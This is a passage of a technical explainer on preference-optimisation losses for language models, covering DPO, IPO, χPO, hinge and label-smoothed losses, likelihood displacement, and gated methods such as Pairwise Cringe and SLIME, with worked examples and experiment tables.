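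Their example has four responses and n comparisons. The reference model writes a safe response half the time and each of two rare responses with probability 1/(2n). The fourth response takes the remaining probability. The safe response has reward ½, one of the rare responses has reward 1, and the other two have reward 0. The probability that neither rare response appears in the data doesn't shrink as n grows, and when neither appears, there is no way to tell from the data which of the two is the good one.

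Suppose the fitted reward favours the wrong response. With n = 10 and β = 0.1, the DPO formula gives this worthless response 94% of the probability, up from 5% in the reference model. The average true reward falls from 0.30 to 0.03. RLHF with the same fitted reward has the same optimum, so it would give the same result. A larger β reduces the damage but also keeps the model from moving towards the safe response. Huang and colleagues prove that no choice of β gives DPO a good compromise as n grows.

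χPO, a variant of DPO, replaces the KL penalty with a mixture of the KL divergence and the χ² divergence. The χ² divergence penalises the average of the ratio π(y)/π₀(y) instead of the average of its logarithm. This limits the increase in a response's probability to a factor of about 1 + R/β, or 11 instead of 22,000. In the example with n = 10, the worthless response gets 26% and the safe one 72%, for an average reward of 0.36. χPO requires only a small change to DPO's loss, replacing log z with z + log z, where z = π(y)/π₀(y). It also clips the reward gap to between −2R and 2R.

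Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on Pythia-1B, a small language model, using a dataset of summaries. The table gives the win rates against a fixed baseline, with GPT-4o as judge and three seeds per setting.

| β | Epochs | DPO win rate | χPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3% | 56.1% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% | 50.6% |
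| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4% | 52.8% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% | 51.6% |

β clearly matters to DPO in runs of this length: after one epoch, the larger value gives a win rate nearly four times as high. The result of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues concerns the optimum and doesn't make β irrelevant before training gets there. But the β that works for one epoch doesn't protect a longer run, since DPO's win rate at β = 0.05 falls by 18 points between the first epoch and the fourth. χPO loses 8.5 points over the same range, so the stronger penalty slows the decline there without preventing it.

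The χ² term doesn't give a pair with one recorded preference a finite optimum either. As the losing response's probability approaches zero, log z still goes to minus infinity, so the gap between the two responses grows without limit. In χPO, the clip stops the widening, because the loss on a pair becomes flat once its gap reaches 2R.

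## What happens to a model as the gaps widen?

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities, so it doesn't change when both fall by the same amount. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this likelihood underdetermination. Training can therefore lower the loss by widening the gap while making the model less likely to write the preferred response.

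The running example can go this way as easily as the way shown earlier (β is again 0.1):

| Stage | Preferred | Other | h | Predicted preference | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −60 | −58 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Both fall a little | −65 | −70 | 7 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Both fall a lot | −75 | −103 | 30 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

In the last row, the model is e^15 ≈ 3.3 million times less likely to write the preferred response than before training. The effect on each word matters more than the effect on that exact text. If the response is 40 words long, its average log-probability per word has fallen from −1.5 to −1.875, so the probability of a typical word has fallen from 22% to 15%. At each point in the response, roughly seven percentage points of probability have moved to other words, and no comparison in the data covers the continuations that start with them.

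Real runs show the same pattern. In the long GPT-2 run by Sasaki and Sato, the average log-probability of the preferred responses fell from −247.2 after one epoch to −308.3 after 1,000, and that of the dispreferred responses fell from −258.9 to −436.9. The gap grew by 117 because the dispreferred responses fell by 178 and the preferred ones by only 61. Shorter training has a similar effect. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) followed ten randomly chosen preferred summaries while Llama-3-8B trained on them with DPO for four epochs, and all ten lost probability throughout.

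### Why the preferred response falls

In 2024 several groups tried to explain why training in favour of a response should make it less likely. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, worked out what a single training step does. Write gₐ for the gradient of the preferred response's log-probability with respect to the weights, and g_b for that of the other response. A step on the DPO loss moves the weights along gₐ − g_b, which changes the log-probabilities by approximately

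C(|gₐ|² − gₐ·g_b) for the preferred response, and

C(gₐ·g_b − |g_b|²) for the other,

where C is the learning rate times β times the push σ(−m). The gap changes by C|gₐ − g_b|², which is never negative. The preferred response still falls whenever gₐ·g_b is larger than |gₐ|². With |gₐ|² = 4, |g_b|² = 9 and gₐ·g_b = 5, the preferred response changes by −C and the other by −4C, so the gap grows by 3C. If the two lengths are the other way round, both responses become more likely, which is a problem when the dispreferred response is a harmful one. Yuan and colleagues call this coupling gradient entanglement.

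In these formulas, the gap m affects only C, so it changes the length of the step but not its direction. A pair in the wrong order can therefore lower the probability of its preferred response just as a learned pair can, and by more per step, because its push is larger. Gradients also change during training, but the condition does not single out pairs that are already in the right order. Continued training on those pairs prolongs the fall but usually doesn't cause it.

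With a target margin, a pair stops changing the model once its gap reaches the margin, but until then its updates go in the same direction as they would without one. When Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries, the average log-probability per word of both responses fell under IPO and under SimPO, which scores responses by their average log-probability. The preferred response's log-probability rose under methods that add an explicit reward for it.

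The gradients overlap largely because the responses share words. Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of short messages. When the two responses were only "Positive" and "Negative", the preferred one became more likely. When both continued with the same words, such as "sentiment based on my judgement", the preferred one became less likely, and longer shared endings made its probability fall further. Training raises the probability of the shared words after "Positive" and lowers it after "Negative", but the two contexts are so similar to the network that much of the lowering also affects the words after "Positive". The formula doesn't fit these runs exactly. The preferred response became less likely even when gₐ·g_b was too small to cause it, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to the first-order approximation.

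*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) recounts an argument that the fall in the preferred responses' probability is inevitable, but that seems too strong. Averaged over responses drawn from the reference model, log(π/π₀) equals minus a KL divergence, so it can't be positive. The argument holds if the preferred responses are typical of the reference model, as they roughly are when developers have just fine-tuned it on them. But each preferred response was chosen as the better of two, and log(π/π₀) could rise on average for the preferred responses while falling by more for the rejected ones.

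### Where the probability goes

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) called the fall "likelihood displacement". They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. To keep the setup as simple as possible, they trained on one prompt at a time, with one-word responses. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed.

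The models were first fine-tuned on the preferred words, then trained with DPO. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "No" and "Never" gained. These are the largest falls during training, averaged over ten runs. Other cases were harmless. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of it went to the same word in lower case or with a space in front.

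A small made-up example shows how "Yes" can profit from a comparison between "No" and "Never". A language model turns the prompt into an internal vector and scores each possible next word by the inner product of that vector with the word's own output vector. Training to prefer one word to another moves the internal vector along the difference of their output vectors. Let the first coordinate stand for negation and the second for being a common one-word answer. The difference between "No" and "Never" is then (−1, 2), and a step of that size has the following effect:

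| Word | Output vector | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (2, 1) | 0 | 0.85 | 0.24 |
| Never | (3, −1) | −5 | 0.10 | 0.0002 |
| Yes | (−2, 1) | +4 | 0.05 | 0.76 |

The log-ratio gap between "No" and "Never" has grown to 5 and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.47, but the model now mostly answers "Yes". Both words express negation, so the difference between them doesn't point towards it. IPO would not prevent this, because at β = 0.1 its target is ½/β = 5, the same gap as in the table. Razin and colleagues found similar falls in the preferred response's probability when they replaced DPO with IPO.

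Yuan and colleagues had proved that training raises the probability of a preferred one-word response, but their proof assumes that only the last layer learns and that the initial prediction is spread evenly over a set of words. In the made-up example, the damage comes from movement of the internal vector, which the proof treats as fixed.

These one-prompt runs are the clearest case of harm from training on correctly ordered pairs. Fine-tuning had already given the preferred word an average probability between 0.65 and 0.99, so in most runs the model must have ordered the pair correctly before DPO began. The labels didn't conflict, and there was no second prompt to interfere. A rule that skipped pairs already ordered correctly by the model's own probabilities would have skipped most of this training, but a rule based on the implicit reward would not have, because every pair starts at m = 0.

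In longer texts too, how far the preferred response's probability falls depends on how similar the two responses are. Razin and colleagues sum the network's internal vectors over all positions of each response, giving sₐ for the preferred response and s_b for the other, and compute the score sₐ·s_b − |sₐ|². This has the same form as the gradient entanglement condition for a fall. They trained models on sets of 512 pairs with different scores. The higher the score, the further the preferred responses' probability fell, and at the lowest scores it rose. The number of words the two responses shared did not predict the fall.

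### A refusal experiment

Razin and colleagues also tested whether displacement can undo safety training. They had two chat models each write two responses per unsafe prompt, and a judge model labeled each response as a refusal or not. Refusals counted as preferred, and a reward model broke ties. DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate, which it was meant to raise. On the training prompts, the rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The drops were similar on held-out prompts.

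For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so most of the training contrasted one refusal with another. Breaking ties at random led to much the same outcome, so wrong labels don't explain the drop in refusals. Training only on pairs of refusals lowered the refusal rate, and so did training only on pairs of non-refusals. The responses in the harmful pairs were similar to each other. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores, refusals became more common than before training. Adding a reward for the preferred response's log-probability also prevented the drop, but raised the refusal rate less.

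*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) describes another way for probability to move, which Ren and Sutherland named the squeezing effect. Once two responses have diverged, training lowers the probability of the dispreferred response's words in contexts that the preferred response never reaches. Lowering one word's probability raises the scores of the other words in proportion to their current probabilities. Suppose four words have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01, and training lowers the last. A step of size one changes them to about 0.68, 0.25, 0.06 and 0.002. Only the most probable word gains, and the second and third lose probability even though nobody judged them.

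*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports this pattern in Pythia-410M trained on HH-RLHF, where both responses lost probability while outputs that were already likely gained it. Continuing to widen the gap in learned pairs may well do damage of its own, since their dispreferred responses tend to be improbable already. The training push on these pairs shrinks as the gap widens, which limits that damage, but the two effects are hard to separate in a full training run.

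### Why some fall can help

General chat models often improve under DPO while their preferred responses become less likely, and Razin and colleagues take this as a sign that displacement is often benign. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi, Land and colleagues, 2024) studied how the likelihood of responses relates to model performance. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model and Cohere's 35-billion-parameter Command R on UltraFeedback, a public set of 62,600 pairs, and on a private set of more than 100,000. They tried six settings each for DPO, IPO and the hinge loss. Every 50 steps they recorded the log-probabilities of held-out responses, and a reward model compared the trained model's answers to 433 prompts with those of other chatbots.

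The best results came from models between those that gave preferred responses the highest likelihood and those with the widest gaps. In the runs with excessively wide gaps, the win probability under DPO and IPO declined after about 1,000 steps. Repetition can't have caused the decline, because at 32 pairs per step the model had seen only about half of the UltraFeedback data and had not yet trained on any pair twice.

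Shi and colleagues attribute the early improvement to more varied answers. At first the model gives the words of the preferred response high probability, and lowering it makes other good words more likely. The probabilities of the ten most likely next words become more even, and answers become more varied. If the fall continues, the preferred words become less likely than the alternatives, and the distribution narrows again around words that people may not want. Under DPO and IPO, the start of this narrowing often coincided with the point where win probability began to fall. Under the hinge loss, the total probability of the top ten words fell instead, which makes the text more random. Shi and colleagues suggest monitoring both the evenness of the top ten probabilities and their total, and stopping training when they start to fall.

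The settings that produced wide gaps also let the model move further from the reference and lowered the likelihood of preferred responses, so these experiments don't show that the width of the gap itself did the harm. A curve fitted win probability with about a quarter less error than a straight line, but a curve with an extra free coefficient always fits at least as well. In addition, the judge was a reward model rather than a person.

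How far the likelihood of preferred responses can safely fall probably depends on how many good answers a prompt has. On two sets of trivia questions, Shi and colleagues found that models with higher likelihoods for preferred responses recalled facts better. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) points to several studies in which DPO damaged performance on mathematics and reasoning, where only a few responses are correct. Most of the probability that a correct proof loses will go to wrong proofs, whereas a request for a poem has other good answers that may gain it.

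### Fixing the level as well as the gap

Guo and colleagues, at Huawei, traced the freedom in DPO to a part of its loss that is hidden in the usual formula. For a single recorded preference,

−log σ(m) = −m/2 + log(2 cosh(m/2)).

The term −m/2 widens the gap with constant strength ½. The other term pulls the gap back towards zero with strength ½ tanh(m/2), which approaches ½ as the gap widens but never reaches it. The difference between these strengths is the push σ(−m). The pull doesn't depend on which response won, so one could apply it to any two responses, labelled or not. DPO applies it only within the labelled pairs. Guo and colleagues prove that if the pull covered all possible responses, and an optimum existed, the optimum would determine each response's probability and not just the gaps.

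There are too many possible responses to enumerate, so the PRO method groups all those outside the labelled data into one combined response, whose probability is one minus the sum of the labelled responses' probabilities. In the version for pairs, training treats each labelled response as tied with this combined response. If both responses in a pair lose probability, both fall relative to the combined response, and the loss rises.

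In the running example, suppose the preferred response beats the other, both tie with the lump, and the three comparisons count equally. The lump holds practically all the probability before and after training, so its implicit reward stays at zero. The loss is lowest when the preferred response has an implicit reward of 0.76 and the other has −0.76. At β = 0.1, this puts their log-probabilities at about −52.4 and −65.6. The optimal gap is therefore finite, at m ≈ 1.5, and the preferred response has become more likely.

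To test PRO, Guo and colleagues trained Pythia-6.9B on HH-RLHF. Under DPO at β = 0.1, the answers grew much longer during training, and their win rate against the dataset's preferred responses, as scored by a judge model, kept falling. Under PRO, both length and win rate stayed close to their initial values. On Mistral-7B, with the best β for each method, PRO's advantage was smaller. On the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, its length-corrected win rate was 20.2%, compared with 18.4% for DPO, and without the correction the two were about equal. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions, PRO scored 29.0 and DPO 19.2.

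Guo and colleagues conclude that the missing part of the pull is the root cause of underdetermination. Their proof supports this, but their experiments are less conclusive about whether it also causes the harm. PRO both fixes the level of each response and gives the gap a finite optimum, and either change could have produced the gain. KTO, which trains on single responses labelled good or bad and has no difference-only loss, also lengthened its answers, from 113.6 to 235.6 on average, and its win rate dropped by 6.6%. The difference-only loss is therefore unlikely to be the only cause.

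The gap can grow while the implicit reward of the preferred responses stays nearly constant. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* adds ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred responses to a form of DPO that corrects for length. The implicit reward of the preferred responses stayed between −0.07 and 0.05, while that of the dispreferred ones fell to −14.2. The experiment didn't include a run without the fine-tuning term, so it doesn't show how far the reward of the preferred responses would have fallen without it.

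### Overconfident reward models

A separate reward model doesn't generate text, so a fall in its scores doesn't itself make any response less likely. If the scores of all responses to a prompt fall by the same amount, the optimum of the reinforcement learning that follows doesn't change. Problems come from responses whose scores are based on very few comparisons, because reinforcement learning moves the language model towards whichever response has the highest score, even if that score is wrong.

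In the three-response example of Zhu and colleagues, the true scores are 1, 0 and 0. Suppose the third response wins its only comparison by chance, and training stops when its score reaches 3. With a uniform reference model and β = 1, the RLHF optimum gives the third response 84% of the probability. The average true reward falls from 0.33 under the reference model to 0.11, whereas correct scores would have raised it to 0.58.

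If the first response wins the comparison, the reward model is overconfident in the other direction. A score of −3 for the third response is as wrong as a score of 3, but the average true reward rises to 0.72. In this example, exaggerating a gap in the right order doesn't harm the final choice. Harm requires both a misleading label and thin coverage, and the unbounded gap makes it worse.

Zhu and colleagues' remedy, Iterative Data Smoothing, changes the labels during training. Every recorded preference starts with a label of 1. After each epoch, the new label is a weighted average of the old label and the reward model's current prediction. In their language-model experiments the prediction had a weight of 0.7:

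| Model's prediction for the recorded winner | New label | Gap at which the push is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.965 | 3.3 |
| 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| 0.20 | 0.44 | −0.24 |

A label below 1 gives the logistic loss a finite optimum, as disagreement between raters does. The target gap stays wide for pairs the model has learned with confidence and narrows for doubtful ones. In the last row, the model's prediction contradicts the recorded comparison so strongly that the label now favors the other response.

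The method relies on scores and labels changing at different speeds. Frequent comparisons move the scores quickly, before their labels have softened much, so the scores approach the true ones. In a rare comparison, the label moves towards ½ before the scores have moved far, so the response keeps a score near its starting value. The weights have to suit the length of training, because the only resting point of Zhu and colleagues' equations is a gap of zero and a label of ½. With enough training, the method would lose well-supported preferences too.

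With smoothed labels, the reward models that had overfitted after one to two epochs kept improving on fresh pairs. Zhu and colleagues then picked each method's best checkpoint and trained a 125-million-parameter language model against it. With fixed labels, the quality of the language model's answers declined within a few thousand steps, as scored by the large reward model that had labelled the comparisons. With smoothed labels, it kept rising. Picking the best checkpoint amounted to early stopping, which did not prevent the decline with fixed labels. The large model had labelled pairs by sampling from its predicted preferences, so some labels contradicted its own ranking. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of overconfidence on correctly ordered pairs from that of fitting noise.

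## Which objectives stop at a fixed gap, and how?

Training stops widening a gap once the slope of the loss reaches zero. The slope of the logistic loss never reaches zero on a pair with one recorded preference. The simplest way to make training stop at a chosen gap is to make the loss flat beyond it.

### The hinge loss

The hinge loss on a pair with reward gap m is max(0, 1 − m). Its push is 1 for any gap below the target of 1, and zero beyond it. In the earlier single-pair calculation, the gap reaches 1 at t = 1 and stays there. With the logistic loss, the gap doesn't reach 1 until t ≈ 2.7, and it keeps growing after that.

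In 2002, before language models were trained on human comparisons, Joachims's RankSVM applied the hinge loss to the difference between two items' ranking scores. As a support vector machine, it also penalises the length of the weight vector. If the data are separable and this penalty is weak enough, RankSVM picks the maximum-margin separator ŵ. The logistic loss only approaches the direction of ŵ as its gaps grow.

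Zhao and colleagues brought the hinge loss to language models in 2023 with SLiC-HF. The original method applies it to the model's own log-probabilities and adds a supervised term to hold the model in place. Liu and colleagues use a later version that compares log-probabilities with the reference model's and drops the extra term, which leaves

max(0, 1 − βh).

The target for h is therefore 1/β, as *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) points out. PyTorch's documentation offers this loss as an alternative to DPO. It describes DPO as logistic regression on preference data and SLiC as almost a support vector machine.

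Updates from other pairs can still change the gap of a pair that has reached the target. If the gap falls back below 1, the hinge loss again pushes it up at full strength. If the gap widens further, the hinge loss does not push it back down.

### The squared loss of IPO

IPO does oppose them. Its objective, described earlier, sets the best gap between two responses y and y′ at

h = (s(y) − s(y′))/β,

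where s(y) is the probability that y beats a response drawn at random from μ, the distribution behind the data. Nobody can estimate s(y) for a text that appears in the data only once. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues therefore replace the difference s(y) − s(y′) by the recorded outcome I, which is 1 if y won and 0 if it lost, and minimise the average of

(h − I/β)².

For a particular pair this looks wrong, since the average of I is the probability that y beats y′, which generally differs from s(y) − s(y′). It works on average over pairs because h splits into two parts. Write u(y) = log(π(y)/π₀(y)), so that h = u(y) − u(y′). When one expands the square, the only term that involves both the model and the outcome is the average of h·I. The exact objective has the average of h·(s(y) − s(y′)) in its place. Both come to the average of

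(2s(y) − 1)·u(y),

so the two losses differ only by a constant. The proof requires y and y′ to be independent draws from the same distribution. Developers who sample several responses and keep only the best and the worst break that independence.

Each recorded pair then enters the loss twice, once in each order. With the preferred response first, the outcome is 1 and the term is (h − 1/β)². With the other response first, h changes sign, the outcome is 0 and the term is h². Half their sum is

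½[(h − 1/β)² + h²] = (h − 1/(2β))² + 1/(4β²).

The last term is a constant, so training moves h toward 1/(2β), halfway between the two targets of 0 and 1/β. In terms of the reward gap m, the loss is (m − ½)², up to a constant factor, and the push is 1 − 2m. The push falls to zero at m = ½ and is negative beyond it, so training narrows any gap larger than ½.

When responses recur in several pairs, training every pair toward a gap of ½ still produces gaps that reflect how often each response wins. In the ordered example from earlier, a beats b, b beats c and a beats c. The three gaps can't all be ½, because the gap between a and c is the sum of the other two. The least-squares solution is ⅓ for a and b, ⅓ for b and c, and ⅔ for a and c, which are exactly the differences between the responses' win shares of 5/6, 1/2 and 1/6. At this optimum, the gap between a and c is above its target, and the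 pressure to narrow it balances the pressure to widen the other two. In most preference datasets each response appears in only one pair, so the pairs affect each other only through the shared weights, and each gap is trained toward ½.

### Label smoothing

Mitchell's conservative DPO, also from 2023, keeps the logistic loss but treats each recorded preference as wrong with probability ε. The loss becomes

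−(1 − ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m).

This is the formula for a pair on which a share 1 − ε of people agree, so training acts as if every pair came with a few dissenting votes. The push is σ(−m) − ε, the ordinary DPO push minus a constant. It reaches zero at

m = log((1 − ε)/ε),

which is 2.2 for ε = 0.1 and 4.6 for ε = 0.01. Beyond that point the gap narrows again, though never with a strength above ε. Zhu and colleagues' Iterative Data Smoothing also softens labels, but it adjusts each one during training, whereas here ε is the same for every pair throughout.

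The smoothed loss stops at a finite margin because it only approximates the likelihood under label noise. If annotators flip labels at random with probability ε, the probability of a recorded preference is (1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m). This keeps rising towards 1 − ε as m grows, so maximum likelihood under the noise model has no finite optimum. Chowdhury and colleagues show that the smoothed loss is an upper bound on the exact one, obtained by moving the logarithm inside the average. The two losses also differ on pairs whose labels are probably wrong. At m = −6 and ε = 0.1, the gradient with respect to m has magnitude 0.02 under the exact loss and 0.90 under the smoothed loss.

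Chowdhury and colleagues use the same ε in robust DPO, which never stops pushing the gap wider. They correct the loss so that its average over random flips equals the loss on clean labels. The correction adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to the DPO push. For ε = 0.1, this keeps the push on a single pair above 0.125 however wide the gap, and the loss has no lower bound. Flipped pairs get the same extra push in the wrong direction, so the method relies on correct labels outnumbering them. Robust DPO did better than smoothing in their experiments, so believing that labels are noisy doesn't by itself imply that training should stop at a gap.

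### The losses side by side

The table gives the push at several reward gaps. A negative value means training narrows the gap. Multiplying a loss by a constant scales all its pushes equally, so the pattern along each row matters more than a comparison down a column. At the hinge's corner, m = 1, the table gives the value just past the target.

| Loss | m = −2 | m = 0 | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 4 | Stops at m = | h at β = 0.1 |
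|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.02 | never | none |
| Hinge, target 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Squared, target ½ (IPO as first published) | 5 | 1 | −1 | −3 | −7 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Squared, target 1 | 6 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −6 | 1 | 10 |
| Truncated squared, target 1 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Smoothed, ε = 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.02 | −0.08 | 2.2 | 22 |

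The truncated squared loss, max(0, 1 − m)², is one of several losses that Tang and colleagues took from the literature on classification. It equals the squared loss while m is below the target of 1 and, like the hinge loss, is zero once m reaches it.

In the running example, the log-probabilities have reached −57 and −62, so h = 7 and m = 0.7. At this point IPO narrows the gap with a strength of 0.4. The hinge still widens it with its full strength of 1, and the smoothed loss widens it with a strength of 0.23, compared with 0.33 for DPO. The reference model favoured the wrong response by 7.4 to 1. IPO stops when the trained model favours the right one by about 20 to 1, the hinge at about 3,000 to 1, and the smoothed loss at nearly 500 million to 1. The smoothed loss therefore stops at a finite gap, but one so wide that it would do little to keep the model near the reference.

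A short run may end before the gap reaches the smoothed loss's stopping point. In the single-pair calculation, the training that takes DPO to a gap of 2 takes the smoothed loss to about 1.5. IPO covers 98% of the distance to its target by t = 2, about a quarter of the training DPO needs to reach a gap of 2. Smoothing at ε = 0.1 therefore behaves more like a slightly weaker DPO than like IPO unless training is long.

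### Why β values are not comparable

Papers write the IPO loss with two different targets. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues set the target at βh = ½, as do Chowdhury and colleagues, while Tang and colleagues set it at βh = 1. At β = 0.1 the targets for h are 5 and 10, so at h = 7 the first version would narrow the running example's gap and the second would widen it. Tang and colleagues' version needs β = 0.2 to have its target at h = 5. A reported best β for IPO is therefore hard to interpret without the formula.

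Comparing β between DPO and IPO is harder still, since DPO has no target. Tang and colleagues match losses by the minimum of their quadratic approximations near the start of training. That minimum is at βh = 2 for DPO, 1 for IPO in their notation, and ½ for IPO in the original notation. By this measure, DPO at β = 0.1 starts out like IPO at β = 0.05 in their notation, or 0.025 in the original. The hinge has no curvature at the start, so this method can't give it an equivalent β.

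Including a target margin in the loss doesn't guarantee that training stops widening the gap there, either. SimPO uses the loss −log σ(m − γ), where m is the gap and γ is a fixed target margin. Subtracting γ shifts the logistic curve without changing its shape, so the gradient with respect to m still has magnitude one half at m = γ and never reaches zero.

### What a fixed target costs

With the squared loss, the pairs furthest from the target dominate training. At m = −2, IPO's push is five times as large as at the start, and the pair's loss is 25 times as large. Some of these pairs are difficult ones the model has yet to learn, but others are mislabelled. If training on similar pairs has taught the model the right answer, a mislabelled pair has a large negative gap, so the squared loss gives it a large push in the wrong direction. The logistic push never exceeds 1 and the hinge push stays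 at 1 for such pairs, so neither loss lets one pair outweigh the rest to this degree.

The hinge loss's weakness is that it ignores how strong a preference is. The table shows the best gap under each loss when many people judge the same pair, for different numbers of them choosing the first response.

| Share choosing the first response | Logistic | Hinge | Squared, target ½ | Smoothed, ε = 0.1 |
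|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 1 | 0.30 | 1.05 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 1 | 0.49 | 2.11 |
| 100% | none | 1 or more | 0.50 | 2.20 |

The hinge gives the same gap to a bare majority and to near-unanimity. The squared loss gives them different gaps, but on a linear scale, so the gaps for 80% and 99% agreement are closer together than under the logistic loss. When each pair has a single label, only the last row applies directly, and all three stopping losses give a narrow preference the same target gap as an overwhelming one. Some methods therefore give each pair its own target.

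A target for h can also leave the model's own order wrong. If the reference model favours the dispreferred response by 20 in log-probability, h must exceed 20 to reverse the order. At β = 0.1, IPO stops at 5 and the hinge at 10, while smoothing with ε = 0.1 goes just far enough to reverse it. Whether stopping short is a failure depends on the purpose, because the stop limits how far one label can move the model, and here the label strongly contradicts the reference model.

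Like DPO, all of these losses depend only on h, so none of them determines absolute likelihoods. *C-3DPO* (2025) describes how both responses' probabilities fall, sometimes to zero, in several such methods. When a pair overshoots IPO's target gap, IPO reverses the usual update, which also affects absolute likelihoods. In the earlier example, where the two gradients overlapped so much that both responses lost probability, the reversed step raises both probabilities again. If the gradients don't overlap, it makes the preferred response less likely and the dispreferred one more likely.

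### A gate on the model's own probabilities

Two methods address some of these costs by dropping the reference model and measuring the gap directly in the model's own log-probabilities. For a preferred response a and another response b, write

M = log π(a) − log π(b).

M is positive when the model itself puts the pair in the right order. Reaching a target for M therefore takes a larger change on a pair that the reference model had in the wrong order by a wide gap.

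Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, start from a loss for responses labelled simply good or bad. It trains the model to imitate good responses. For each word of a bad response, it draws an alternative from the model's own five most likely words and trains the model to score the alternative higher. This gives some control over where the lost probability goes, which DPO lacks. The Pairwise Cringe loss multiplies the whole expression by a gate,

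σ((k − M)/w),

where k sets the gap at which the gate is half closed and w how gradually it closes. Once the preferred response is much more likely than the other, the gate is nearly shut and the pair has little influence.

The gate never closes completely. With w = 10, it has the same shape as the DPO push at β = 0.1, except that it depends on M instead of h, and k shifts it. Xu and colleagues used k = −10 and w = 10 in their first round of training. With these settings, the gate in the running example starts at 0.31, where M = −2, and falls to 0.18 when M reaches 5. For a pair with M = −20, the gate is 0.73. The gate also adds its own push to widen M, because a larger M closes the gate further, which lowers the loss.

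Xu and colleagues, at Meta, tested the method on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for following instructions. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 instructions with human preferences. A judge model then compared the trained model's answers with an older OpenAI model's answers on 805 prompts. For a second round, the trained model wrote four responses to each of 20,000 more instructions, and a reward model picked the best and worst response to each as a new pair. The win rates are averages over three seeds.

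| Method | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Cringe loss without a gate | 45.9% | 47.7% |
| Cringe loss with a hard cut-off | 47.8% | 49.9% |
| DPO | 50.2% | 53.6% |
| Pairwise Cringe | 52.0% | 54.7% |

The model scored 36.7% before preference training and 48.5% after RLHF with PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm. In their main comparison, Xu and colleagues report 54.7% for Pairwise Cringe after two rounds and 50.2% for DPO after one. Most of that difference comes from the second round. When both methods get two rounds, Pairwise Cringe leads by 1.1 points, which is less than the standard error of about 1.8 points for a single evaluation on 805 prompts. On preferences simulated by language models, Pairwise Cringe led by more after one round, scoring 50.6% against 46.8% for both DPO and PPO. It did about as well as DPO in a separate task, training GPT-2 Medium not to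 repeat itself.

The gain over the version without a gate is larger, at 6 to 7 points in both rounds, so the gate does help this loss. But it does several things at once: it reduces the weight of learned pairs, raises the relative weight of badly misordered ones and pushes M up directly. The ungated loss has no term that compares the two responses, so some of the gain may come just from adding one.

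The soft gate also beat the hard cut-off, which drops a pair entirely once M passes k. Xu and colleagues suspect that the soft version does better because it always supplies some gradient. Their settings suggest another explanation for the first round. There the hard cut-off was also at −10, so the model trained only on pairs where it favoured the dispreferred response by at least 10 in log-probability. It skipped every pair that it already ordered correctly, but also many that it had wrong. In the second round the cut-off was at 10, which kept all the misordered pairs in training, and the soft gate still won by 4.8 points. (The published code divides log-probabilities by length, unlike the formula. A difference of −10 per word would almost never occur, and the first-round model with the hard cut-off clearly learned something, so the runs probably used the totals.)

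### A cut-off with protection for likelihoods

Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, combine a hard cut-off with a soft gate. They use the difference in average log-probability per word, Δ, so that length matters less. With their settings, the part of the loss that separates the responses is

max(0, 1.5 − Δ) × σ(−2.5(Δ − 1)).

The first factor makes the loss exactly zero from Δ = 1.5 onwards. The second reduces the push before that. The push is about 1.2 at Δ = 0, 0.8 at Δ = 1 and 0.22 just below Δ = 1.5, then drops to zero at 1.5.

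Few pairs are likely to reach this cut-off in the single epoch that Afanasyev and Iov train for. If both responses in the running example are 40 words long, Δ is only 0.125 when the log-probabilities are −57 and −62. For Δ to reach 1.5, the difference between the log-probabilities would have to grow from 5 to 60.

Two further terms deal with absolute likelihoods. One rewards the average log-probability of the preferred response with a constant strength of 0.1. The other penalizes low probabilities for the words of the dispreferred response. It is weak for words with a probability above about 29% and grows steeply below that. For a word at 1%, it pushes the probability up with a strength of 1.5, which is more than the separating term's maximum downward push. Because the first term's strength is constant, the complete objective keeps raising the preferred response's probability after Δ reaches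 1.5, which can widen the gap further.

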